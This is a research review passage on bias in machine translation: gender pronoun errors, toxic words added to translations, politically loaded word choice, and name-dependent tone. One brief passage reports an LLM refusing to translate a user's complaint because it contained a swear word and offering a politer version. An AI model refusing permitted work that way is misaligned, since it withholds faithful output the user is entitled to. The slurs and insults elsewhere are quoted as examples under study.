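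Stewart and Mihalcea generated up to 3,000 sentences in each of Spanish, French and Italian by combining 100 occupations with five romantic situations and six words for partners. They translated the sentences into English with Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services. Amazon's service did best on same-gender couples but got the pronoun right in only 51% of those sentences, compared with 100% for couples of different genders.

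A system could get a perfect score on different-gender couples while ignoring the lawyer, by always writing "his" before "wife" and "her" before "husband". The same rule would score 0% on same-gender couples. Amazon's 51% suggests that it used the gender of the first noun some of the time and followed something like this rule the rest of the time.

Accuracy on same-gender couples varied from 15% for judges to 66% for athletes. It was much lower with "husband" or "wife" than with "fiancé" or "fiancée", even after Stewart and Mihalcea adjusted for language, service and occupation. They acknowledge that a masculine noun such as *el abogado* sometimes refers to a woman, so a few of the apparent errors on male couples may be defensible. This argument is much weaker for female couples, but accuracy on them was only slightly better.

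### How a model can have the answer and not use it

A system might make these errors because it never detects the gender in the source, or because it detects it but gives it too little weight. *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows* (Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) found strong evidence of the second cause in a small encoder-decoder system trained for the study to translate from French into English.

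The 3,394 test sentences all follow the pattern of "La boulangère a terminé son travail" ("The baker has finished her work"). French *son* agrees with *travail*, "work", not with the baker, so the system has to get the baker's gender from *la boulangère*. The system wrote the right pronoun 76.5% of the time when an article and a noun both marked the person as a man, but only 33.1% of the time when both marked the person as a woman.

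To test whether the encoder had captured the baker's gender, Wisniewski and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict it from the model's internal representation of a single other word, such as *terminé*. At the encoder's last layer, the classifier was right 87.9% of the time on average, compared with about 50% when they shuffled the labels. Representations throughout the sentence therefore contained information about the baker's gender.

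They then compared the system with a language model they had trained on only the English half of the same data. This model received "The baker has finished" but no French. The average probabilities for the next word were as follows.

| What the model sees | "his" | "her" | Ratio of "his" to "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words only | 0.158 | 0.022 | 7.2 |
| English words and a French source about a woman | 0.278 | 0.216 | 1.3 |
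| English words and a French source about a man | 0.589 | 0.037 | 15.9 |

The French source made "her" about ten times as likely, so the system was clearly using it. But the English context alone favoured "his" by about 7 to 1, and evidence that the baker was a woman shifted the ratio by a factor of only about 5.6. It would have needed a factor of more than 7.2 to put "her" ahead. (The language model is a separate system, so its probabilities only approximate the starting point of the translation system.)

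The frequency of the job title also mattered. When a feminine title was common enough to be a single token, "her" was more likely than "his" (0.315 to 0.232). When the system split the title into three tokens, "his" was more likely (0.295 to 0.185). Feminine titles are often rarer than masculine ones, so this effect puts women at a disadvantage even without any stereotype about the job.

Wisniewski and colleagues trace the imbalance to training. "His" was twice as common as "her" in their data, and a model can often predict "his" correctly from the English words alone. Training changes a model mainly when its predictions are wrong, so sentences about men do little to train it to use the French. To correct this, they added a penalty for confusing the pronouns, but accuracy for women rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points, to about 35%.

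Something similar happens in speech translation, where the speaker's voice can be a cue to gender. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) reports cases where a model encoded the speaker's gender correctly but still produced the wrong gendered form in the translation.

### Testing whether LLMs use the pronoun

Ordinary accuracy gives a model credit even when it is right only because it followed a stereotype. To avoid this, *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) introduced minimal pair accuracy, which gives credit only when a model correctly translates both sentences in a pair that differs only in "he" or "she". A model that always follows the stereotype gets one sentence in each pair right, so its ordinary accuracy is 50% and its minimal pair accuracy is zero. In the dedicated translation systems the study tested, feminine pronouns affected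 the translation only when the job was stereotypically female.

Manna and colleagues applied this measure to LLMs in their March 2026 paper, which also measured which gender a model assumes when it has no cue. Llama2, a general model, had an ordinary accuracy of 48.9% in Italian but a minimal pair accuracy of only 13.1%. It never used the feminine form *la meccanica* for a mechanic. TowerInstruct, a related model trained for translation, had a minimal pair accuracy of 36.7%, slightly below the 38.5% of mBART, an older encoder-decoder system. Switching to LLMs had therefore not solved the problem by itself.

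Ordinary accuracy for women rose from 23.3% with Llama2 to 52.0% with TowerInstruct, but for men it fell from 80.8% to 72.9%. Part of the change could therefore be a general shift towards feminine forms. Such a shift can't explain all of it, because a model that simply wrote more feminine forms would start getting the "he" sentence wrong in many pairs.

By November 2026, Manna and colleagues had found much larger gains in TowerPlus, which developers made from the general model Gemma2:

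| Target language | Gemma2, pairs correct | TowerPlus, pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10.2% | 64.3% |
| French | 10.4% | 70.5% |
| German | 23.9% | 79.9% |
| Spanish | 20.4% | 87.0% |

Manna and colleagues also looked for the parts of the models that make this possible. Attention heads are small components that let a model draw on other words as it writes. The researchers ranked the heads by how strongly they attended to "he" or "she" while the model wrote the job title, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. They did this only for pairs that the model had translated correctly.

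In TowerInstruct, switching off four of the 1,024 heads changed the model's preferred Italian article from feminine to masculine in 74.3% of the sentences about women. The preference changed in only 9.5% of the sentences about men. TowerPlus was more robust but showed the same pattern. Switching off seven of its 672 heads changed 27.2% of the feminine articles and 0.6% of the masculine ones. Switching off random heads had almost no effect.

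These models probably produce the masculine form by default and need the pronoun to correct it. Without the attention heads that process the pronoun, they still translate a sentence about a man correctly because the default matches. Manna and colleagues caution that masculine cues might affect the translation in some other way that their method does not detect.

All the models in these experiments are small. Leading commercial LLMs may do better, but in July 2026 ChatGPT still translated a male housekeeper as the feminine *la governante*, as it had in September 2025. It also left out the pronoun, as Italian allows, so the reader could not tell that the housekeeper was a man.

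### Errors in natural text

WinoMT's sentences come from templates, and half of the gendered ones go against a stereotype, so ordinary text should be easier to translate. Rescigno and colleagues tested this with ConGA, their annotation scheme, on English sentences from TED talks translated into Italian by TowerInstruct and mBART.

When the English specified a woman and the Italian marked her gender, TowerInstruct used the feminine 104 times and the masculine 8 times, an error rate of about 7%. The counts for mBART were 88 and 25, an error rate of about 22%. TowerInstruct never used the feminine for a man in 173 cases, and mBART did so only twice in 167.

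One error came from a sentence about women who had to stop working when they married. Both systems wrote *sposate*, the feminine form of "married", and then referred to the same women with the masculine pronoun *li*.

The published precision scores, such as 31.8% for TowerInstruct's masculine forms, look far worse than these error rates because they count every masculine form given to a person of unspecified gender as incorrect. They therefore combine cases where the model had to choose a gender with cases where it contradicted the source. TowerInstruct used masculine forms for 215 people of unspecified gender and feminine forms for 35, so most of its lean toward masculine forms in natural text came from sentences that didn't specify gender.

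The same model got only 36.7% of WinoMT pairs right in Italian. Real talks are probably easier because they repeat cues, as when a speaker mentions "women" and then "they", and include fewer people who defy a stereotype. The error rate could therefore be 7% for women overall but much higher for female mechanics. The counts are also small, and only one linguist annotated the sentences.

### Instructions and extra information

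Stating a person's gender clearly in the source does not always prevent a stereotyped translation. In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, Vanmassenhove (2024) gives the example of "My husband is a kindergarten teacher", in which Google Translate turned the husband into a *kleuterjuf*, a Dutch word for a female teacher. Labels for the speaker's gender, like those in the speech translation experiment by Bentivogli and colleagues, do improve agreement. But Vanmassenhove notes that in an earlier system of hers, such labels also often led to different vocabulary for men and women.

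An LLM also accepts instructions. Sant and colleagues tried several prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat, each with five example translations, and measured the model's WinoMT accuracy in Spanish.

| Content of the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary example translations | 53.3% |
| Examples with more gendered words | 49.9% |
| The same kind of examples and an explanation of gender bias | 50.6% |
| Invented examples that resemble WinoMT | 49.8% |
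| The invented examples with short reasoning steps | 65.0% |

Telling the model about gender bias did not help. Its translations improved only when the examples showed it how to work out whom the pronoun referred to before translating. This fits the evidence that the model had trouble connecting the pronoun to the right person, which a general warning doesn't address. But translations of ordinary text got slightly worse, with BLEU falling from 22.9 to 21.8. Some of the gain may reflect practice on sentences built like those in the test, though Sant and colleagues also saw improvements on two other gender tests.

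Asking a model for gender alternatives can create new errors. Vanmassenhove had GPT-3.5 translate 50 English sentences into Italian. When she asked only for a translation, two of the results contradicted a gender specified in the source. One turned a female classmate into *un compagno*, a man. When she asked for all possible gender alternatives, 17 of the 50 responses contained gender errors. The model sometimes varied the gender even where the source specified it. For a sentence about "my mother", it offered versions about a father, a brother and a sister.

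*FairTranslate* (2025) found a milder conflict when it tested four LLMs on translation from English into French. Prompts with more guidance on inclusive language improved translations that called for inclusive forms, but tended to lower scores for sentences about men and women. These models are all several generations old. Newer LLMs that reason before answering may work out the pronoun without being shown how, but that needs testing on sentences that go against stereotypes.

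### What a smaller gap would mean for the argument

If systems keep improving on such sentences, the second premise will be closer to true. A defender of the argument could then fairly say that a clear source prevents a kind of bias that a story prompt can't, because the source gives the system a correct answer to follow. TowerPlus's 87% in Spanish supports this.

A source makes it possible to avoid the bias, but how much bias remains depends on the system. Gemma2 and TowerPlus translated the same English sentences into Spanish, and Gemma2 got 20% of the pairs right while TowerPlus got 87%. The difference came from the training that taught TowerPlus to use the pronoun.

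Higher scores on WinoMT could also exaggerate the progress. Stanovsky and colleagues warned in 2019 that a system could easily overfit to a test of this size, and the test's sentences have been public ever since. A smaller gap on new sentences with unfamiliar jobs, couples and sentence structures would be more convincing.

A system that rarely mistranslates gender can still make nearly all of its errors on one group. In the TED sentences, the English specified and the Italian marked the gender of 285 people, 112 of them women. TowerInstruct got the gender of only 8 wrong, less than 3%, and all 8 were women translated as men. If each error had been equally likely to affect anyone, the chance of all 8 falling on women would have been about $(112/285)^8$, or less than one in a thousand. That calculation treats the errors as independent, which they may not be if several occurred in the same talk.

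## Insults and other content the system adds

A translation system can change what the source says, as when it turns a female doctor into a man, but it can also add something the source never mentions. In one test, a system translated "I love being chubby" into French as "J'adore être une grosse chatte". *Grosse* ("fat") roughly matches "chubby", but nothing in the English corresponds to *chatte*, which means a female cat and is also a vulgar word for the vulva.

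Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, use this sentence to illustrate added toxicity, which is insulting or obscene language that appears in a translation but not in the source. The toxicity here came from a hallucination, meaning output that the source doesn't support. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes hallucination as a well-known but atypical problem in translation. Added toxicity can also come from mistranslating a harmless word. When translating "Hi! I'm a gangly child" into Catalan, the same system translated "gangly" as *malparit*, roughly "bastard".

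In both cases the system failed to follow the source, contrary to the second premise. Whether this is bias depends on whether the insults affect some groups more than others.

### Counting insults

Many measurements of added toxicity rely on lists of offensive words. The program ETOX searches for the listed words, and researchers flag a translation if it contains more of them than the source. The lists come from *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a Meta project that built a translation model for 200 languages. Professional translators started from an English list and could add terms specific to their own culture. The lists cover profanities, common insults, hate speech, pornographic terms and some words for body parts.

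Word lists are easy to inspect because anyone can see which word triggered a flag. But they flag harmless uses of words that are offensive only in some contexts, such as "prick" in a sentence about an injection. They also miss insults made of ordinary words, which *ReSeTOX* (2023) describes as a huge shortcoming. For example, a word list would not flag "People like you shouldn't be allowed to have children." Matching words is also difficult in languages that don't put spaces between them, and a list first written in English may lack insults that have no English counterpart.

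The main alternative is a classifier, a model that learns from sentences people have labelled as toxic or harmless. *MuTox* (2024) introduced one for speech and text in many languages. A classifier can catch an insult made of ordinary words, but it is harder to tell why it flagged a sentence, and its results depend on who labelled the sentences it learned from.

### A test in 164 languages

Costa-jussà and colleagues used HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 English sentences about people. The sentences combine templates, 30 nouns and nearly 600 descriptions, as in "I am a disabled parent." The descriptions cover 13 demographic axes, such as ability, race and ethnicity, and sexual orientation. None of the English sentences contained a word from the English toxicity list, so any listed word in a translation counted as added.

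The researchers translated all the sentences with a model from *No Language Left Behind*. They analysed 164 target languages and left out 36 others, mostly because their program couldn't separate the words reliably. The missing languages include Hindi, Bengali and Japanese.

Added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% of sentences, depending on the language, with an average of 0.36%. All but 13 languages were below 1%. The 5% maximum is partly artificial, because the researchers dropped languages whose higher rates they blamed on faulty word lists. A language's rate of added toxicity had almost no correlation with its overall translation quality (−0.06).

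Native speakers then checked every flagged sentence in eight translation directions:

| Target language | Flagged | Confirmed as toxic | Confirmed share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 4,951 | 1.05% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 4,757 | 1.01% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 1,827 | 0.39% |
| French | 898 | 897 | 0.19% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 765 | 0.16% |
| Catalan | 158 | 158 | 0.03% |
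| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 20 | 0.004% |
| Chinese (traditional) | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The lists were accurate for most of these languages, but more than half of the flags in simplified Chinese and over a third in Persian were false alarms. The native speakers also read up to 300 unflagged sentences per language, chosen from the types most likely to cause trouble. French had the highest share of sentences with missed insults, at 2.9%. The native speakers counted only missing forms of listed words, such as plurals, so the lists may have missed more.

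Six languages had rates above 2%: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. None of them was part of the human check, and some of their figures look doubtful. In Yoruba and Luo, most of the flagged words translated something other than the description of a group, usually "worst" in sentences such as "I think disabled parents are the worst." This could be a repeated mistranslation, or an ordinary word that happens to be on the list. The best-supported high rates are therefore the roughly 1% for Basque and Kinyarwanda.

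Across all the languages, the demographic axes with the most added toxicity were sexual orientation (1.5%), gender and sex (0.7%) and ability (0.4%). Nonsense words such as "blicket", which don't describe any group, had an even higher rate of 3.0%. Some of the added toxicity may therefore come from arbitrary translations of unfamiliar words. But the common English words "gay" and "lesbian" were also among the descriptions that most often became offensive. In some cases the system used a word with a related meaning but a very different tone, such as translating "queer" as *marica*, a Spanish slur for a gay man.

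### How much the source contributes

The formula for translation conditions each token on both the source and the tokens already written, but it doesn't fix how much each of them counts. Costa-jussà and colleagues measured this with ALTI+, a method that traces influence through the layers of a model. If $r_{t,s}$ is the share of the influence on output token $t$ that comes from source token $s$, then the source contribution is

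$$c_t = \sum_{s=1}^{n} r_{t,s}$$

for a source of $n$ tokens. The remaining share, $1 - c_t$, comes from the translation so far. In the sentence with *chatte*, the system relied more on its own earlier French words than it did in an example of a correct translation.

The task was the same in both cases, but a system with a low source contribution behaves more like a language model continuing its own text. The source can therefore limit the output much less, even when the user still asks for a translation.

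The measured link with toxicity is weak, though. Among output words that translated a description of a group, the source contributed 40.1% on average when the word was toxic and 40.7% when it wasn't. Costa-jussà and colleagues report a significant correlation between source contribution and toxicity in 84% of the languages with any added toxicity, meaning that the median contribution differed significantly between toxic and non-toxic words. With hundreds of thousands of sentences per language, a very small difference can be statistically significant. The researchers write that low source contribution "may play some small role".

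They treated a source contribution below 40% as a sign of hallucination. By this standard, 54% of the toxic words were likely hallucinations, but so were 45% of the non-toxic ones. The threshold is close to the average, so it doesn't single out unusual cases. Many of the other toxic words were probably mistranslations, in which the system used the source but still produced an insult.

Unstable translations were another warning sign. A reliable system should translate "disabled" in much the same way whether the next word is "parent" or "friend". To measure this, the researchers used Gini impurity,

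$$G = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of nouns with which a description receives translation $i$. If the translation is always the same, $G$ is zero. It can exceed 0.9 only if there are at least 11 different translations.

When $G$ was above 0.9 and the source contribution was below 40%, 0.60% of the translations used a toxic word for the description, compared with 0.30% overall. Flagging all translations in this range would catch 22% of the toxic ones, but it would flag 11% of all translations, nearly all of them harmless. The researchers therefore recommend using the two measures to explain toxicity, not to detect it.

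### Cleaning the training data

Filtering the training data is a more practical way to reduce added toxicity. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained small systems for the eight translation directions in their human check, with and without sentence pairs in which one side contained more listed words than the other. Removing these pairs reduced the toxicity count from 2,320 to 247 in Spanish and from 3,697 to 70 in Kinyarwanda, with almost no change in translation quality. Much of the added toxicity in these systems therefore seems to have come from mismatched examples. However, the filtering and the test used the same word lists, so insults missing from the lists could have remained undetected.

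A stricter filter removed every pair with a listed word on either side, and the Spanish count fell to zero. But a system trained without any insults may be unable to translate one faithfully. *ReSeTOX* instead re-learns the model's attention weights, which affect how much the model draws on each word.

### Later benchmarks

Tan, Hansanti and colleagues found similar rates with a larger benchmark in *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024). They combined human translations of templates, nouns and descriptions into about 6 million sentences in eight languages, including English. They then tested another model from *No Language Left Behind* on translation into and out of English. Added toxicity was at most 1.7% when measured with the word lists and 2.3% with the MuTox classifier.

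Tan and colleagues also had a human translation of each sentence. With the word lists, they counted toxicity as added only if the output had more listed words than both the source and the human translation, so that they would not blame the system when a correct translation needed a listed word. The rate of added toxicity was highest for descriptions of ability in translations out of English and for descriptions of body type in translations into English.

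By 2026, the measured rates on ordinary text were very low. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including the LLM Gemma 3, on translation between English and 207 other languages. Their detector flagged between 0.25% and 1.1% of translations into English and less than 0.1% of those out of English. They concluded that none of the models added a meaningful amount of toxicity.

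They also warned that their test sentences may not provoke much toxicity, unlike HolisticBias, which is full of descriptions of groups. They could evaluate their toxicity classifier, OmniTOX, in only 30 languages. Given a random toxic sentence and a random harmless one, it scores the toxic one higher 86% of the time on average, but only 66% of the time in the worst language (guessing would give 50%). Nobody knows how many insults it misses in languages without labelled data.

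### Fluent additions by LLMs

Older translation systems often hallucinated in obvious ways, for example by repeating one word dozens of times. LLMs fail in more varied ways, and *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) widens the definition of hallucination to include output in the wrong language and refusals to translate. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, found a refusal among translations from a 2024 competition for translation systems. A user's complaint about a file that wouldn't open contained a swear word, and the LLM offered to translate a more polite version instead. This response is also unfaithful to the source, although it withholds toxicity rather than adding it.

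The additions that Vasileva and Sim found hardest to detect were only a word or two long and fitted the context well. One English sentence described the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" as a threat to peace, without naming the country. The Dutch translation named North Korea. That may have been correct, but the sentence could equally have been about Iran. Human translators also make helpful additions, such as spelling out an acronym, so a detector can't treat every extra word as an error.

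LLMs add much worse content when they can barely translate the source language. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested commercial systems on sentences about COVID-19 and other medical subjects. GPT-5.4-mini turned a Dinka sentence about screening patients with fever into a claim that people are "lazy, foolish, and full of anger and hatred". Gemini turned a Dinka sentence about antiseptic soap into an instruction that some people "should be killed immediately". A Nigerian Fulfulde sentence about ways to measure mortality became "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll." A detector that looks only for insults would probably miss this last mistranslation, which could do real harm in a pandemic.

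In another case, Gemini translated a Kanuri sentence about face masks in Panama as text about the Panama Papers and how the wealthy hide their assets. The model apparently recognised one word and continued with something it associated with that word, much as it might in open-ended writing. Because each new word also depends on the earlier output, a false start like "The Panama Papers" makes further text on that subject more likely.

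These examples come from a preliminary analysis that focused on poor translations, and Bansal and colleagues didn't count how many outputs were racist, sexist or violent. They had four people rate 42 of Gemini's translations from Dinka and 42 from Hindi. Depending on the rater, 38% to 60% of the Dinka translations contained a critical error, compared with 0% to 2.4% of the Hindi ones. Critical errors included incomprehensible or misleading text as well as insults. Still, the gap suggests that how well a source constrains the output depends heavily on how well the model understands the source language.

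### What a low average can hide

Translation systems rarely add toxic content in widely used languages, which largely supports the argument that a source text limits how often bias occurs. When native speakers checked translations of FLORES-200, a standard test set of more formal sentences, they confirmed only five toxic items across the same eight translation directions.

Even rare errors add up in a large service. Google Translate translates about a trillion words a month, which is about 50 billion sentences if each has 20 words. If it added an insult to just one sentence in a million, it would produce 50,000 insults a month.

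The average also shows little about who receives the insults. In French, 0.19% of all the HolisticBias translations were toxic, but Costa-jussà and colleagues found 218 toxic mistranslations of "queer", about a quarter of the confirmed French cases. Each description appears in about 780 sentences on average, so roughly 28% of the sentences with "queer" were affected in French. In Kinyarwanda, nearly half of the sentences with "queer" had a toxic mistranslation of the word, compared with about 3% in Catalan.

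"Queer" is hard to translate because English speakers have used it both as an insult and as a neutral description. In a sentence like "I am a queer parent", though, the speaker is clearly not insulting anyone. A French speaker who looked at a random sample of the translations would see almost no toxicity, but someone who used the system to describe themselves as queer could encounter it often.

### "Terrorist" in Instagram profiles

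In October 2023, Instagram's "see translation" feature added an accusation of terrorism to a harmless profile. The profile contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic phrase *alhamdulillah*, "praise be to God". According to the BBC's *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios*, the translation was "Praise be to God, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". The man who posted the example wasn't Palestinian and was testing a problem a Palestinian friend had told him about. He said the problem had lasted at least three hours. Meta, which owns Instagram, apologised for "inappropriate Arabic translations" and said it had fixed the problem.

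The task left the system very little freedom, since "Palestinian" was already in English and only the Arabic phrase needed translating. 404 Media reported that the same user tried the Arabic phrase alone and got "Thank God". The accusation appeared only when the profile also included "Palestinian" and the flag. This is good evidence that the reference to Palestinians triggered the error, although a test with "Jordanian" and a Jordanian flag would have shown whether another nationality had the same effect.

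Two researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, suggested that the system had learned the association from racist text online. This is plausible, because nothing in the profile was about terrorism or fighting, but it is still a conjecture. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box* noted six days after the apology that Meta still hadn't explained the cause. In a March 2024 letter, Senator Warren's office (2024) complained that Meta hadn't provided the information she had requested about its treatment of Arabic and Palestinian-related content.

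Errors like this are hard to catch automatically. "Terrorist" isn't a swear word, so a list of profanities might not include it. Vasileva and Sim tested a detector that looks for two or three consecutive words with no counterpart in the source. It might have caught "are fighting for their freedom". But after the user posted about the problem, Instagram's translation changed to "Palestinian terrorists", the flag and "Praise be to Allah". This version added only the word "terrorists", and the detector can't find single-word additions.

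## Word choice and political framing among acceptable translations

Instagram's translation "Palestinian terrorists" was plainly an error, because nothing in the profile mentioned terrorism. The word is harder to judge when the source does describe an attacker. Hebrew news reports often call a member of an armed Palestinian group a *mechabel*. The usual English translation is "terrorist", but some news organisations avoid that word in their own reporting, and a translator working for one of them might write "militant" or "gunman". All three words can refer to the same man, but "terrorist" expresses condemnation, "gunman" means only that he has a gun, and "militant" is somewhere in between.

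The third premise, that only one translation is acceptable or that the differences between acceptable translations are harmless, fails here because several translations could be acceptable and the choice between them matters to the people described. As with unspecified pronouns, a skew shows only across many translations, for example if a system writes "terrorist" for attackers from one group and "militant" for attackers from another when the source uses the same word for both. To find it, researchers have to keep the source wording fixed, change the group and compare the translations.

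The third premise covers words without an exact counterpart, where even a careful translator has to pick one of several near matches. Some loaded substitutions instead break the second premise, that the system follows the source. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how LLMs answer political survey questions, pairs "Russia's unprovoked invasion" with "Russia's special military operation". Both phrases refer to the same war, but most languages can express either, so a translator who replaced one with the other would misrepresent the source. *Towards English* (2026) describes a similar failure in legal translation into Mizo, a language of north-east India, where a system translated "accused" as *pawikhawihtu*, "troublemaker", which implies that the person is guilty.

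### Contested terms in Hebrew and English

*Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) compares politically sensitive texts with translations between Hebrew and English by ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0. It looks at terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria", the Israeli government's name for the West Bank. An English translator can keep the biblical name, which many readers associate with Israel's claim to the territory, or write "the West Bank", which most English speakers will recognise but which loses that association.

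ChatGPT-4's translations leaned to the left of the source when it translated from Hebrew into English, and to the right when it translated from English into Hebrew. Claude's and Gemini's translations stayed closer to the source.

The reversal fits better with a tendency to choose the most common wording in the target language than with a single political preference. If ChatGPT-4 applied one preference everywhere, both translation directions should have shifted the same way. English texts about the conflict mostly use "the West Bank", while "Judea and Samaria" is much more common in Hebrew, so a system that favours likely words would move the text towards the conventions of its new readers. Levit and colleagues also note that LLMs have difficulty with Hebrew, for which much less training text exists, and this could account for part of the difference.

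A shift that depends on the target language would be hard to catch with back-translation, a common check in which someone translates the output back into the original language. If *mechabel* became "militant" in English and then *mechabel* again in Hebrew, the check would show no change.

All three models had the same source texts and the same words to choose from, but only ChatGPT-4 showed a marked lean, so having a choice of words didn't make the bias inevitable. These models are now old. *ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs in six languages on translation scenarios where ethical approaches conflict, and found that current models mostly default to representing the source faithfully. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) reports that machine translation preserves moral content, based on collections of texts labelled for that content. Both results support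 the argument, though a model that aims to be faithful must still choose between equally faithful words.

### Translating a document and analysing it

*The Language You Ask In* (Smirnov, 2026) is mostly about how ChatGPT interprets a political text, though researchers sometimes cite it as evidence of political bias in translation. Smirnov gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English version of a 2019 statement by Ukrainian civil society groups, which listed "red lines" that the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky, should not cross, such as holding separate talks with Russia. He wrote all his prompts in Russian in one conversation and in Ukrainian in another. Each time, he asked ChatGPT to translate the statement, then analyze its political meaning, and finally describe the people who signed it.

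The model's two analyses differed sharply. In Russian, it called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision" of an elected president. In Ukrainian, it called them a professionalised, pro-Western civic elite that restrained those in power "from below". Both gave the same facts, including the date, the kinds of organisations involved and Zelensky's 73% of the vote. Smirnov thinks the most likely cause is the training text, since Russian state media produce much of what is written in Russian about Ukrainian civil society. He also considers whether the model was adapting appropriately to different readers.

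Smirnov published the transcripts but didn't analyse the translations in them, which don't show the same political split. The Russian and Ukrainian versions are both abridged, and both keep the word "aggressor" for Russia in the passage about ultimatums. The Russian version is harsher towards Russia on two points. It mentions sanctions against the "aggressor state" and talks with Russia's "occupation structures", while the Ukrainian version mentions sanctions against "the RF" (the Russian Federation) and omits the occupation structures. The Ukrainian version is harsher on a third point, referring to Russian "information aggression" where the Russian version has "information war".

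This is a rare case in which one model performed both a tightly constrained task and a looser one on the same document. The political slant appeared in the looser task, as the argument predicts. But Smirnov ran only one conversation per language, so chance could explain some of the contrast, and one document isn't enough to show how the model usually translates.

### Recipes for an enemy

In *We're Cooked!* (September 2026), Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov summarise Smirnov's result as a finding about translation. Their own study also has translation in its title but tests something slightly different. They asked eight LLMs to translate a recipe into the language of the "aggressor", the "enemy", the "coloniser" or, as a neutral comparison, the "neighbour", without naming the language.

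The recipes were in English, and the researchers wrote the requests in 16 other languages, with English as a baseline. A request in Ukrainian might come with a recipe for borscht, and one in Arabic with a recipe for maqluba, a Palestinian rice dish. Every language also had a version with ordinary pancakes, to remove the dish's national association. The researchers ran each combination ten times, which gave 15,680 responses. The temperature was zero, so the repetitions should have been nearly identical, and the number of distinct tests is closer to 1,568.

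A human translator given such a request would probably ask which language the client meant. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked more often than the other models, but models often picked a language without asking. All eight translated into Russian when the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, and into Arabic when it was in Hebrew. They also agreed on Spanish for Portuguese requests and Lao for Thai ones, though the word "neighbour" may explain this better than the hostile words do. Apart from English, Russian was the most common choice overall, and Mistral Large wrote in Russian even for some Spanish and Portuguese requests about an "aggressor". No model defaulted to the language of its developer's country.

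Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 11 different combinations of request language and output language, GPT-5 produced 25, and the four Chinese models produced between 35 and 42. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite fell in the same range as the Chinese models, with 39. When the dish was pancakes instead of a national dish, the models chose the most common language more often, which suggests that the national dishes had given them an additional hint.

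These results show how LLMs fill in something an instruction leaves out. This is more like choosing a gender when translating a Finnish sentence that doesn't specify one than like choosing between "militant" and "terrorist". Gorovaia and colleagues didn't examine the wording of the translated recipes, and they warn against reading political intent into the results. Translating a Ukrainian's recipe into Russian doesn't amount to endorsing a view of the war, and an answer in English may only reflect how much English there is in the training data. Another LLM, GPT-4o, classified all the responses, and the researchers report descriptive patterns without statistical tests.

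Users of a translation service could still encounter a milder form of the problem. If a single word in a request can change which language a model uses, it might also change the tone of the translation. Testing this would require requests that name the target language and differ only in the framing word.

### Names that change the tone

An older experiment comes closer to the ideal test because it keeps the source wording fixed and changes only the person described. Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn (2022), in *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation*, took English words that can be either flattering or insulting, such as "proud", and had systems translate them into Chinese. Chinese has separate words for being pleased with an achievement and being arrogant about it, so the system has to pick one.

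One commercial system made these choices for sentences that differed only in the name:

| English sentence | With "Alice" | With "James" |
|---|---|---|
| [Name] is slack. | lazy | leisurely |
| [Name] concocted this plan. | fabricated | formulated |
| [Name]'s speech is very sensational. | appalling | startling |

A reviewer who saw only the sentence about Alice would have little reason to object to "lazy", which is a normal translation of "slack". The comparison with James reveals the problem. (The translation of "concocted" as "formulated" is arguably too kind to James, since the English word usually suggests something dubious.)

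Wang and colleagues then put the names of celebrities from seven occupations into 30 such sentences and counted how many translations had the positive meaning. They tested Google Translate, Bing Translator and Amazon Translate but did not disclose which results came from which system. In one system, the least favoured name got 14 positive translations out of 30 and the most favoured got 20. The ranges for the other two were 12 to 21 and 13 to 18.

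These ranges compare the two most extreme names in a long list, so they exaggerate the typical difference, and some of the variation may be arbitrary. In the system that Wang and colleagues examined in detail, men and women had similar averages, despite the examples with Alice and James. The system translated sentences about athletes more positively than those about actors, and sentences about female politicians more positively than those about male ones.

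The researchers also replaced the names with descriptions of race and nationality. "Black man" and "Japanese man" got the most negative translations from the same system, and "Asian" and "Australian" got the most positive. Adding "man" or "woman" to a nationality often changed the score considerably, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the group and how much from the phrase. Even so, the results are direct evidence of a kind of bias that tests of grammatical gender can't detect, in a task where the system could only choose between two dictionary meanings.

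This probably happens because names appear in different contexts in the training text. A popular singer's name appears near praise more often than a gangster's, so the system can learn to use the name as a clue to whether "proud" is a compliment. Using context is sensible when it indicates the meaning, but a name alone is weak evidence of whether this particular person is being arrogant.

Wang and colleagues tried to break the link by randomly replacing names in the training sentences with others of the same type, so that each name appeared in many contexts. They report that this effectively removed the problem without reducing translation quality. Because the source sentences and the available Chinese words stayed the same, the system had as much freedom as before, but its translations were fairer.

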